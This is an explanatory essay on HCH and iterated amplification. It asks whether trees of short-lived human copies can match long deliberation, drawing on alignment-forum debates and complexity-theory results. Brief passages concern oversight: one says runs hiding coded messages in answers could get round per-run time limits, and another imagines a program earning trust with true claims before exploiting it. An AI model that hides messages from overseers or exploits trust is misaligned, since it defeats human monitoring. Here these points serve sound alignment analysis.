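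Small slips matter over so many steps. If each copy gets a step of the comet calculation right 99.99% of the time, the chance of getting all 55,999 steps right is less than 0.4%. If three copies do every step and the majority decides, the chance rises to 99.8%, as long as their slips are independent. This triples the labour but adds little time, whereas a long deliberator who did every step three times would need 84 years instead of 28. Slips of the pen may well be close to independent, but if the original person has misunderstood the method, all three copies will get it wrong. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where checking must remove more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that careful people could remove errors faster than they make them.

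Christiano's case is less detailed for questions without fixed rules. You can ask the oracle how best to approach a question, which considerations you have missed, or what is wrong with a proposed method. He suggests you could match contemporary physics by considering every possible theory and thinking through each argument in unlimited detail. Similarly, he later guessed that a tree like cousin_it's could get someone from no calculus to general relativity. A lack of evidence is a separate limit. Without the relevant measurements, nobody can work out exactly how much Mars weighs by thinking for two days or three million years.

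### The dispute over equivalence

Cotra's house example came from an exchange about whether people could train an AI system that knows more than they do. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, had compared this to a business owner drawing up a contract with a lawyer. Only the owner knows what they want, and only the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected that an owner who also knew the law would end up with a much better contract than the owner and lawyer could produce together.

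Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an ordinary owner might do just as well after studying the relevant law for a year. A year of study would normally be impractical, but Shah said amplification offered some hope of getting the same benefit. Wentworth objected that amplification adds more people and doesn't give any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely, and explained that he finds it easiest to think first about what a person would gain from thinking for a long time, then whether HCH would bring the same gains, and finally whether amplification would bring the same gains as HCH.

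The argument needs each of these steps, and the middle one was disputed. Wentworth saw no reason to expect HCH to give the same benefits as long thinking. Cotra answered with the house example, and Wentworth replied that it assumes the problem can be split up. Cotra agreed, but added that for training AI safely, the assumption only has to hold for the question of how good the AI's proposed action is, which would need to break down into parts of a manageable size.

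The house-hunting example shows that a tree of copies can replace long thinking when someone already knows how to split the task, but it gives no reason to think that most tasks are like that. Cotra's narrower question is not obviously easier, because judging whether a plan for a new power station is good may require understanding most of what its designers understood.

Cotra had also described HCH as a proposed way to replicate the effects of one person thinking for a long time. One reply was that no individual copy in HCH thinks for long, even if a copy and all its helpers do between them, which is why so much depends on splitting problems into small pieces. Cotra had been aware of this and said that the replication isn't guaranteed to work.

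Shah then made the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert can be as capable as an expert, even if the team isn't literally equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Shah said the comparison with long thinking was mostly a way to make this plausible. Wentworth found the weaker claim more sensible, and said that talk of long thinking wrongly suggests that the tree and the long deliberator have the same structure. Shah agreed.

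The weaker claim requires much less thinking. Shah's example was a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies. If each had only fifteen minutes, they would think for about 36 trillion trillion years in total, while a lawyer might have spent 10,000 hours learning to draft contracts. The team would have more than enough labour, so if it fell short of the lawyer, either its members couldn't divide the work or the lawyer had learned something that no amount of short thinking could replace. For example, some of a lawyer's skill may come from seeing which of their contracts led to disputes five years later. The copies would need a record of that experience because they couldn't work it out by thinking.

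Another participant in the discussion understood the hope to be that a large group of short thinkers would split up its goals well enough to be comparable to one person thinking for a long time, and Christiano confirmed this. He said that if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but nobody knows whether all will go well. On this account, the equivalence is a hope about what HCH might achieve, so one can't use it as a premise in arguing that HCH will work.

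One of the earliest objections to HCH assumed that a tree of copies would match one person thinking for longer. In the comments on paulfchristiano's definition, Richard_Kennaway asked what is gained if Hugh passes only smaller questions to the machine and does the rest himself. In his view, even a machine faster than Hugh would only give him sooner the answer he would have reached unaided. This is roughly right for the comet, but when a question would take three million years, the machine's speed determines whether Hugh gets an answer at all. Wentworth and the others disagreed about whether the answers would be the same for a contract or a scientific theory.

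### Work that may be hard to delegate

Wentworth argued elsewhere that some thinking, such as judging expertise, can't be outsourced at all. If you know too little about a field to tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, you probably also know too little to tell who could make that judgement for you, or who could choose that person, and so on. Asking more copies doesn't obviously help, since you have to decide which of them to believe. Unlike a short-lived copy, the long deliberator can spend five years becoming an expert and then judge for themselves.

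Another example is knowing what the question means. Wentworth argued that a written question is already a stand-in for what you really want to know. Someone studying the nature of knowledge may write down a neat definition, work on it for months, and then notice that it no longer matches what first puzzled them. They can notice this because they still have the original puzzle in mind, while a copy four levels down the tree has only the written question.

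Joe Collman, who took part in that discussion, thought that a careful person could deal with much of this. The top copy could pass the question on without splitting it to something like a scientific community, in which some teams try different approaches while others criticise and summarise their work. Copies could ask about anything ambiguous, use pointers to look up why someone had asked a question, and spend more than 99% of their effort on checking. Collman concluded that Wentworth had shown that HCH is inefficient, but not that it is incapable.

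Wentworth answered that checking helps only if you know what to check for. If the copies are failing to ask an important question and you don't know what it is, watching them work won't reveal the gap. Wentworth accepted that the same is true of a person thinking alone. But that person has to rely on their own thinking anyway, so a faithful simulation of them thinking for a very long time would do at least as well as they would have. Every departure from that simulation needs a separate argument that it doesn't make such gaps more likely.

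Collman's reply works best for gaps that are obvious to someone new to the problem, and these may be common. Having several copies do the same work also protects against the mistakes of any single copy. For deeper gaps, Wentworth seems to be right that more copies add little, but the case for the long deliberator is also weaker than it looks, because a person who thinks for decades may eventually find the missing question, or may settle on the wrong one in the first year and never reconsider it.

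### What would it mean to think for 10,000 years?

So far the long deliberator has been the fixed standard for judging the tree. Christiano pointed out in the 2021 exchange that it isn't really clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to make the phrase precise.

Nobody lives that long, so the comparison has to assume something about what happens to the person in the meantime. Even if they didn't age, they would forget things. After 3,000 neighbourhoods, the house-hunter would remember almost nothing about the twelfth and would have to look it up in their notes, much as the next worker in a relay would. The longer someone thinks, the more they depend on their notes, and the smaller their advantage over a relay of short-lived workers. But they keep their skills and habits, which a relay has to rebuild with each new worker.

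The person who deliberates for years would also change. Someone who starts looking for a house at 30 and finishes at 58 will have found the best house for a 58-year-old, whose children may have left home. The tree finishes overnight, before the person's needs have changed, so it could give a better answer to a question like this even if it thinks less well. If a question has the same right answer for everyone, such as where the comet will be in 2100, the change in the person matters only if it makes them better or worse at the work.

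Over 10,000 years a person's values might change too. People who describe ideal judgement as what someone would conclude after thinking for a very long time usually assume that the thinker would still want roughly what they wanted at the start. Christiano noted that HCH doesn't automatically guarantee this, and neither would a person somehow living for 10,000 years.

Values can go wrong in a tree even though every copy starts out the same. Wentworth described a copy deep in the tree that ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above passes it on, so the most persuasive claims travel furthest, whether or not they are true. If just one copy in a million sent such a message, cousin_it's tree would produce about 1,100 of them. Copies who know about the danger could refuse to pass on anything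 that doesn't answer the question they asked, but they might then also reject a real warning. The long deliberator also meets persuasive bad arguments, one at a time and with years to reconsider them, but accepting a single one can distort all the thinking that follows.

Collman, who otherwise defended HCH, thought that very long reflection on one's ultimate values is among the tasks that suit it least, because the people reflecting would have to change significantly along the way. Copies with only a day each may not have time to change that much.

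*implementing our considered judgment* concedes that a 4-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. Even if 4-year-olds got perfect answers to every question they thought of asking, they wouldn't know what to ask, and they would play terrible chess. But a real 4-year-old who spent twenty years thinking about political economy would grow into a 24-year-old who might know a great deal about it, while the copies in a tree of 4-year-olds would never grow up.

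Christiano hopes that adults have passed a threshold that children haven't. An adult knows to ask how to approach a question, and a few days gives them time to use the reply. If there is such a threshold, an adult's copies could learn through questions and answers most of what a single person would learn by living longer. If not, Christiano accepts that the child's failure is a strong sign that adults would fail too, although the adults' considered judgement would probably still be much wiser than they are. He adds that the time available matters as much as the person. An adult who had to answer within a few seconds would do no better than the child, because they would have no time to make sense of the oracle's replies.

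## What is lost when each copy has only a short time?

An adult with a few seconds can make little use of an oracle, while Christiano hopes that a few days might be enough. Most versions of the tree set a limit between these, at ten or fifteen minutes or a day. When time runs out, the copy disappears along with everything it hasn't written down, and whoever continues the work starts from the notes. This wastes a few minutes per copy on some tasks, but on others it may prevent the copies from finding the answer at all.

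### The cost of starting again

A programmer who has spent an hour looking for a bug knows which parts of the code matter, which explanations they have ruled out and what they were about to try next. Someone who takes over has to rebuild that context first, even if they are a copy of that programmer.

A simple model gives a sense of the cost. Let t be the per-node time, r the time a copy spends reading itself in, and w the time it spends writing up its results for others. The useful time is then:

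`u = t − r − w`

Suppose each copy spends seven minutes reading to catch up and two minutes writing up its work. A copy with ten minutes has one minute left for the problem, so an hour of work on the problem takes 60 shifts. If each copy has an hour, two shifts are enough, and the second can stop early.

| Per-node time (minutes) | Useful time per shift | Shifts for an hour of useful work | Total time spent |
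|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | impossible | – |
| 10 | 1 | 60 | 10 hours |
| 11 | 2 | 30 | 5.5 hours |
| 15 | 6 | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 21 | 3 | 1.5 hours |
| 60 | 51 | 2 | 1.3 hours |

An extra minute helps most when copies have little time left after reading and writing notes. If that takes nine minutes, giving each copy eleven minutes instead of ten doubles the time left for work and halves the number of shifts. Notes that took one minute less to read would have the same effect. Copies with nine minutes or less spend all their time reading and writing, so adding more of them doesn't help.

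The overhead uses up labour in both a tree and a relay. It also delays a relay, but it doesn't necessarily delay a tree, where many copies can read at the same time. Ought's preferred way of simulating instant replies also has a fresh worker take over whenever a reply arrives, so a node that asks ten questions one after another needs eleven workers, who together spend 99 minutes reading and writing.

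The model assumes that the notes never get longer. Suppose instead that the first worker in a relay needs three minutes to read the question, and that every ten minutes of useful work add one minute of reading for everybody who comes later. Writing up still takes two minutes. Each worker then has slightly less useful time than the one before, and the total useful work approaches a ceiling. With r₀ for the initial reading time and c for the reading added by each minute of useful work, the ceiling is:

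`(t − w − r₀) / c`

For ten-minute shifts the ceiling is (10 − 2 − 3)/0.1, or 50 minutes, however long the relay runs. For one-hour shifts it is 550 minutes, so making shifts six times as long raises the ceiling elevenfold. The workers can exceed this ceiling if they can summarise the notes without losing anything important, or if each needs to read only a small part of them. A tree relies on the second condition, because each node is supposed to need only its own question.

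### What the overhead model leaves out

The model values all useful minutes equally, so sixty separate minutes are worth as much as an unbroken hour. This overstates what short shifts can achieve when the work consists of noticing connections. In a 2022 discussion of splitting problems among copies, an engineer described working on teams of about ten people, who had to explain things to each other constantly until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once somebody noticed that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. One person has to know about both things at once to see such a solution, so copies who each understand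 one component may all do their jobs well and never find it.

Each copy also loses the skills it would have learned by carrying on, though it starts with all those the original person already has. If a problem requires Hungarian and the original speaks none, a copy can write a good phrasebook for its successors, but they won't become fluent by reading it.

Hunches are harder still to pass on. Someone who has worked on a proof for a month may distrust one approach without being able to say why. They can write "I don't think this will work", and a copy of the same person at least knows how reliable their hunches usually are. But if the problem changes slightly, the copy can't tell whether the hunch still applies, whereas the long deliberator can, because their distrust may change with the problem.

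Some of the things the model leaves out favour short shifts. A fresh copy avoids the tiredness and attachment to one's own ideas that come with long deliberation. Writing notes can also be useful thinking, since people often find the gap in an argument when they try to explain it. And if one copy spends twenty minutes writing a clear introduction, that can save a thousand others five minutes each. The model describes fairly well how overhead grows as the time limit shrinks, but it can't show whether the lost context was essential.

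### An input one second too long

Christiano constructed an example in which the lost context is always essential. He defines an obstruction as a division of all policies (rules for what to do with each input) into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. Repeating the amplification doesn't help, because each result is still in the lower group.

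To construct an obstruction, suppose a person's brain encodes a random function, f. You read the person a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and at the end they reply with f's value for that string, which is 0 or 1. The replies follow no pattern, and the only way to find f's value for a string is to read the person the whole string.

1. Let every copy of the person last for N seconds. No copy can hear more than N digits, so each can reveal the value of f only for strings of up to N digits.
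2. Put all these values in a table. Anything a single copy does with f, one could also do with the table.
3. Now let copies consult each other. Each of them still uses f only on strings of up to N digits, so the table is enough to reproduce what the whole team does.
4. Amplify again, with this team as the helpers. The same argument applies, and it applies after every further round.
5. The table gives no information about strings of N + 1 digits, because f is random. On those, the team can only guess.

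For copies with ten minutes each, N is 600. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ strings of up to 600 digits, and even copies who had gone through all of them would be right only half the time about a string of 601 digits. The long deliberator needs ten minutes and one second to work out the answer for that string.

Letting one copy hear the first half of the string and another the second half solves the problem for some functions, but not for f. If the person's reply depended only on whether the string contained an odd number of ones, the first copy could write down "odd" or "even", and the second could continue from there. For f, the reply depends on what hearing the digits did to the person's brain. The first copy can't put that into words, so it can't write anything that would help the second.

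Real thinking presumably lies between these extremes. A listener's opinion of an hour-long symphony, for instance, is not random. Six copies who each heard ten minutes could describe much of what they heard, but the ending may feel earned only to someone who also heard the beginning.

According to Christiano, whether the obstruction matters depends on what f contains. If f is only a list of random digits, the obstruction doesn't matter, because other random digits would do just as well. If f encodes a person's values, which they might discover only after long reflection, he thinks an AI system trained without it could still be acceptable. Such a system could understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want to fall behind their competitors. It could learn the finer points of their values later. A commenter objected that a system with only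 a rough idea of what people consider terrible might do something terrible before anyone could correct it.

Christiano worries most that f might contain information about how to act effectively, such as how to predict accurately. Systems built from short-lived copies might then lose out to rivals without the limit. Nobody has shown that human expertise contains anything like f. The example proves only that limiting each copy can limit the whole team, whatever its size.

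### Learning physics one day at a time

A more realistic test is a task that requires years of learning. In 2016 Christiano proposed having copies of one person write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each copy has one day, and the original person has never encountered calculus.

The natural way to write such a book is for at least one copy to understand the theory, but one day may be too short for this person to learn it, whatever they are shown. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, none of whom understands the theory alone, and together they would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard.

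Two years later, paulfchristiano was more hopeful. In the comments on his definition of HCH, he wrote that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark" for cousin_it's ten-level tree, at least if the copies can use pointers. He added that it is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would typically do all day.

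Parts of the answer are fairly easy to imagine. Many people can do long division without knowing why it works, and a copy near the bottom of the tree could similarly apply one rule of calculus to one expression by following a page of instructions. Other copies could repeat the step to catch mistakes. Together, the copies might work out how far Mercury's orbit should shift each century according to the theory, although none of them could explain what the calculation was about. The method can be very inefficient, since the tree has three million years of labour available.

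Copies who know no physics are useful for testing how well the book explains the theory, because each can read an explanation as a student would and report the sentence where it got lost. But the last chapters assume the earlier ones, which may take a reader months to absorb, and each copy has only one day. The copies could therefore test the opening chapter properly, but not the last one. They could check the later chapters against rules such as "define every term before using it", though a book can follow many such rules and still confuse its readers.

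AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave Christiano a similar challenge in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). The copies are intelligent but know only arithmetic, and they can get only as far as algebra in their one day. They have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (rates at which rates of change themselves change) without writing out the enormous table of them. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can grasp a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use this method in a design, let alone invent it.

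The challenge rules out having the copies operate by hand a program more intelligent than they are. Copies with a very limited view could do this in principle, because they can carry out even computations that take exponentially long. Yudkowsky compares this to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer one step at a time. The dog's good nature would not affect what the computer did. Christiano wants the tree to act as its members would wish, but they can't ensure this if none of them understands what it is doing.

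Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties. He also agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be split up, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions and testing them experimentally.

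The time limit is only part of Yudkowsky's objection. His first concern was that a whole made of well-meaning parts might not be well-meaning itself, and he also argued that imitating people faithfully enough would take a dangerously powerful AI. But he thought longer lives would help somewhat. He believed a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he wasn't sure that people of slightly below-average intelligence who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. Both groups are made up of copies and can be any size, but only the long-lived copies have time to learn something difficult and then use it.

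### Could the copies match Ramanujan?

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who died in 1920, compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without proofs. Other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could know everything known to an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, but saw no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results. Zhu also noted that no mathematician since seems to have shared Ramanujan's style.

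Zhu's main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

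Written out, the reasoning is quite short. The houses on the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those on the right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives:

`x² = n(n + 1)/2,  which is the same as  (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1`

Mathematicians call an equation of this form Pell's equation, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting this off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. In every second fraction, starting with 3/2, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the required range.

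One mathematically minded reader of Zhu's post thought an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation here within a minute and think of continued fractions almost immediately afterwards. The reader also doubted the most famous story about Ramanujan, in which G. H. Hardy visited him in hospital and mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, a mathematician who has proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this down before he came to England. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step of his results.

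This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but no easier for short-lived copies to match. Any copy would have time for his minute of insight, but not for the hundreds or thousands of hours that prepared him for it. Copies of Ramanujan himself would start with that preparation, while copies of someone without it would have to find another way to match him.

The street puzzle can be divided among short-lived copies. Each copy can take a single value of n, work out n(n + 1)/2, and check whether the result is a perfect square. There are 451 values from 50 to 500, so 451 copies could find the answer in a few minutes without any insight. They wouldn't find the continued fraction, though, or learn that there are infinitely many such streets. Labour can replace intuition when the possibilities are few and each is easy to check, but for most of his results, Ramanujan had to think of the formula before anyone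 could check it.

### What it costs to reconstruct an intuition

A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that HCH would try to match the theorem-prover by taking the program apart, finding out how and why it works, and then reproducing the same kind of reasoning. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that HCH would have a large enough budget. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, a budget of kN, for some modest k, would be enough to gain all the knowledge contained in the computation. But understanding a tangled program may require new theory. Understanding a program with Ramanujan's intuitions, for example, might require a good account of how confident to be in unproved mathematical statements. The commenter thought that the required budget could easily grow faster than linearly with N, perhaps even faster than any polynomial.

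Suppose using an intuition takes N hours, where N is a thousand. If reconstructing it takes kN hours and k is 10, that is ten thousand hours. If the time grows with the square of N, it is a million hours. If the time grows exponentially, no tree that anyone could build would be large enough.

Another commenter suggested a less demanding policy, in which the copies rely only on computations they can understand in the time they have. This would be safe, but it would exclude insights like Ramanujan's.

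A reply in a follow-up discussion argued that the copies may use an intuition simply because it works. They can ask as a sub-question whether Ramanujan's past claims have turned out to be true and, if so, give some credence to his next one without knowing how he arrived at it. This can fail when something is going on inside the source that its record doesn't reveal. For example, a program might produce true statements to earn people's trust and then exploit that trust once it had enough of it. A good record wouldn't rule this out, so the copies would have to understand the program itself.

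This answers the worry about cost when a source of intuitions already exists and its motives aren't in doubt. It lets the copies benefit from a Ramanujan's intuitions but gives them no way to develop such intuitions themselves. Rohin Shah had a more general reason for caution about such examples. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies is so much larger than any human organisation that it could use quite different strategies, so people's sense of what a team could never do may be unreliable. That is fair, but enlarging the tree adds more short stretches of thought without making any of them longer. Shah's point is strongest for results that a huge search could find, as in the street puzzle, and weaker for those that require someone to have absorbed a subject.

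### Why limit the time at all?

Despite these problems, one reason to impose short shifts is that short samples of thinking are much cheaper to collect as training data than long ones. Yudkowsky understood Christiano's one-day limit this way, reasoning that nobody could collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month.

The other reason for the short time limit is safety. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, in which Zhu explains Christiano's plans, describes starting with a question-answering system that has broad knowledge but can reflect only briefly on each answer. The limit is meant to stop the system from doing anything dangerous that its human overseer couldn't recognise as such. Its trainers can then teach it to be cautious and helpful before they use it to build more capable systems. Christiano had no major disagreements with this account.

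How long the shifts should be depends on which reason for the limit matters more. If the limit only saves money, people should lengthen the shifts whenever they can afford to. If it also provides safety, every extra hour reduces that safety, and the overhead model doesn't include this loss.

### Ten minutes or a thousand days?

A thought experiment from a 2019 online forum exchange separated these reasons. Suppose someone has trained a model to answer any question as an average person might after thinking about it for ten minutes. Suppose also that the operator can change a setting to get the answer the person would have given after 1,000 days, with the running time growing in proportion. Would there still be any point in splitting questions among many ten-minute runs? And would one run of 1,000 days be any more dangerous than 144,000 runs of ten minutes, which add up to the same time?

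The participant who replied thought that the limit is usually meant to save money. A shift only has to be long enough for the worker to get real work done instead of spending all of it loading and unloading context, which is the problem that r and w describe. On this view, safety depends mainly on what the runs send each other. Each run should try only to answer its question and shouldn't hide coded messages in the answer. This matters more than the time limit because runs that could pass on secret messages could together carry on a longer train of thought, however short each run was.

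Splitting the work then matters only if it changes how the thinking happens. If people naturally think by breaking questions into parts, 1,000 days of thought are already much like a network of short runs, and the choice between them matters little. If people normally think in some other way, splitting makes the work harder, because each run must put its state of mind into words and the next must recover it. The benefit is that somebody can read what passes between runs. An inspector can't see the half-formed hunches that a long deliberator keeps and a short-lived copy loses.

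The respondent also questioned whether the setting could work as described. A model trained on ten-minute thoughts might be unreliable after 100 days, because people who have thought about something for that long are in states of mind that never occurred in training. Multiplication doesn't have this problem, because a program that has learned the right steps from small numbers can repeat them for large ones. But many learning methods fit a curve only where they have seen data. A random forest, which predicts by averaging the training examples most like the new case, can follow the curve x³ closely between 0 and 10 and be far off at 100.

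The questioner replied that the model might simulate something like a brain, one step at a time. If ten minutes took 100,000 steps, 1,000 days would take about 14 billion, but each step would follow from the last in the same way. The questioner also expected recordings of people thinking for ten minutes to be a tiny part of the training data. Most of it would be ordinary text, some of which came from very long thought, such as a paper that took a year to write. This is a reasonable objection to the argument from cost, although a finished paper usually leaves out the false starts and changes of mind behind it.

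Both participants agreed that the underlying question is whether anything happens in people's minds over 1,000 days that doesn't happen in the first ten minutes, and that this is an empirical question. The questioner asked more generally for the smallest x such that what can happen in a brain during x minutes of thinking about a question is not meaningfully different from what can happen during 1,000 days. In a second version, x is the smallest number of minutes for which learning to imitate that much thought is no easier than learning to imitate 1,000 days of it.

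Neither of them suggested a figure, and there may be no single one. Someone calculating a comet's path by hand meets every kind of step within about the first hour. A second-year student of general relativity uses concepts that were beyond them in the first year, so x for that student could be a year or more. Ten minutes, which was also the limit when programmers tried solving puzzles in a relay, seems too short for most work that requires learning.

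Finding x would help in choosing how long each copy gets, but that could still be too short. In Christiano's example, the person listens to one more digit every second, so nothing new in kind happens after the first few seconds. Yet copies with ten minutes each can't find the value of f for a string of 601 digits, because they can't pass on how hearing the first 600 changed them.

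## What can short-lived copies compute in principle?

Short-lived copies cannot compute Christiano's random function because none of them can put into words how hearing 600 digits changed them. In other long tasks, such as the comet calculation, a worker can write down everything the next step needs. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives precise results about what short-lived copies can do on such tasks.

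### Time and space

In complexity theory, time is the number of steps a calculation takes, and space is the amount of memory it uses. A calculation can reuse memory but not time, so it may take many steps while using very little space. For example, counting to a million takes a million steps but needs only enough memory to hold seven digits.

A relay of workers can count if each one adds one to the number in the notes and passes the notes on. But if the notes hold S binary digits, only 2^S different notes are possible. Once a note recurs, workers who always respond to the same note in the same way will repeat the same sequence of notes indefinitely. With 20 binary digits, a note must recur after at most 1,048,576 shifts. A relay can therefore do a very long calculation, but its memory at any moment is limited to what fits in the notes.

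Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved what a tree can do under a similar limit. They study language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can use only the text in their context. Their recursive model gets round this limit by calling itself. It writes a sub-question and pauses while a fresh run of the same model works on it in a separate context. The model then adds the answer to the first run's context and discards the rest of the fresh run's text. The fresh run can make calls of its own.

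Each call corresponds to a node in a tree of copies, and a model that keeps replacing its own text with a summary corresponds to a relay. The theorem limits only the length of the context, S, but this also limits how long a run can think, because a run thinks by adding text and can't erase any. It has to stop when the context is full, like a person who must do all their thinking in ink on a single sheet of paper.

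Suppose S is at least the length of the problem, so that every node can read all of it. Yang and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- A single run with no calls or summaries can solve any problem that takes up to about S steps, and none that takes much more than S² steps.
- A single run that keeps summarising its text can solve the problems that need at most about S units of memory, and no other way of managing a single context does better.
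- Recursive calls of unlimited depth can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, where O(S) stands for some fixed multiple of S.

The tree can do everything the relay can, since a calculation with S units of memory either finishes within exponentially many steps or repeats itself forever. Most complexity theorists believe the relay can't do everything the tree can. A machine can fill 2^S units of memory in 2^S steps, which is more than the relay's notes can hold.

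### One tape cell at a time

The proof turns a long calculation into a tree of small questions. It starts with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any program. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and what state the machine enters next.

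In a simplified version of the proof, a node might receive the question "What is in cell 7 after step 20?" The answer is the cell's symbol and, if the head is there, the machine's state. Because the head moves at most one cell per step, the node only needs to know what was in cells 6, 7 and 8 after step 19. If the head was in none of them, cell 7 hasn't changed. If the head was in cell 7, the rules give the new symbol. If it was in cell 6 or 8, the rules determine whether it moved to cell 7. The node therefore asks three other nodes, each of which asks three more about step 18. Nodes asked about step 0 find the answers in the original problem.

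A node has to read only the problem, the rules, two numbers and three replies. The numbers stay short even if the calculation is extremely long. The number 1,000,000,000 has only ten digits, and S binary digits are enough to number 2^S steps. Nodes with a context of length S can therefore take part in a calculation whose length is exponential in S.

| Steps (T) | Nodes in the plain tree | Different questions | Levels |
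|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 364 | 36 | 6 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 121 | 11 |
| 20 | 5,230,176,601 | 441 | 21 |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1,681 | 41 |

The tree for 20 steps has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3²⁰ nodes. At fifteen minutes per node, the copies would work for about 149,000 years in total, almost all of it spent answering the same questions again. The answer depends on only cell 7 at step 20, three cells at step 19, five at step 18, and so on down to 41 at step 0, which makes 441 different questions. If the copies store every answer where others can find it, they need only 441 nodes, and the total falls to 110 hours.

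Ought treats such storage as an efficiency measure that doesn't affect what amplification can do in theory. In practice, the tape-cell tree would be impractical without it. In the full proof by Yang and colleagues, nodes make separate calls for the machine's state, the head's position and a cell's contents, and the number of calls can quadruple with each step. Storing answers avoids repeated work but requires a large memory, though each node needs to read only a few entries.

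Stored answers don't shorten the longest chain, however. The tree has one level for each of the machine's steps and one for the starting position, and a node can't reply until the level below has replied. Even with unlimited copies, 21 levels at fifteen minutes each take over five hours, while one person with a pencil and a strip of paper could carry out the 20 steps in a few minutes. The tree replaces the strip's long memory by working out each cell again whenever a node needs it, but it doesn't reduce the number of serial steps.

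Extra labour can save serial steps if the machine's whole memory fits into one question. Suppose the copies want to know whether one state of the memory leads to another in 1,024 steps. They can try every halfway state, asking whether the first state leads to it in 512 steps and whether it leads to the last in another 512. After ten halvings, the questions are about single steps. Walter Savitch used this method in a 1970 proof. It is extremely wasteful, because even with only 20 binary digits of memory there are 1,048,576 halfway states to try at each halving.

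The tree must also be very deep to compute more than a relay can. A relay could do the work of a ten-level tree by working through it one node at a time and keeping only the workspaces of nodes that are waiting for replies. At most ten nodes wait at once, so notes about ten times as long would be enough. Yang and colleagues prove that a tree with a fixed number of levels is no more powerful than a relay in this sense. cousin_it's tree of a billion nodes has only ten levels, so its advantage over a relay is that it may finish much sooner.

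### HCH with and without pointers

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had reached much the same result for HCH in 2020. He replaced the person with an algorithm that can solve any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The proofs also assume that every answer in the tree is exactly what the definition of HCH requires.

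In Hubinger's first proof, each copy received the entire tape as part of its question, carried out one step and passed the changed tape to the next copy. This is effectively a relay, and it can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Hubinger then found a better strategy, described in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). The copies ask for the machine's state and the symbol under the head one step earlier, and for the symbols in the two neighbouring cells. This change alone lets the tree solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

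With pointers, the copies can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that some program is certain to answer eventually. Each cell of the tape becomes an item with pointers to its left and right neighbours. A copy changes the current cell and passes the pointers on, so it never has to read a long tape. Ought uses the same construction for trees and relays, so a tree with pointers can't solve any problem that a relay with pointers can't.

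| Arrangement | Class it can reach | What the problems need |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | P | Moderate time |
| Relay with limited notes | PSPACE | Moderate memory |
| Tree without pointers | EXP | Exponential time |
| Tree or relay with pointers | R | Any finite time |

"Moderate" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The table assumes that each copy's capacity can grow this way too, but a person with fifteen minutes has a fixed limit. Complexity classes describe how a problem's difficulty grows, not whether such a person can solve a given case. In a discussion of Hubinger's proofs, one commenter reported being able to solve any logic puzzle of a notoriously hard type if it had fewer than ten conditions, but not being able to multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

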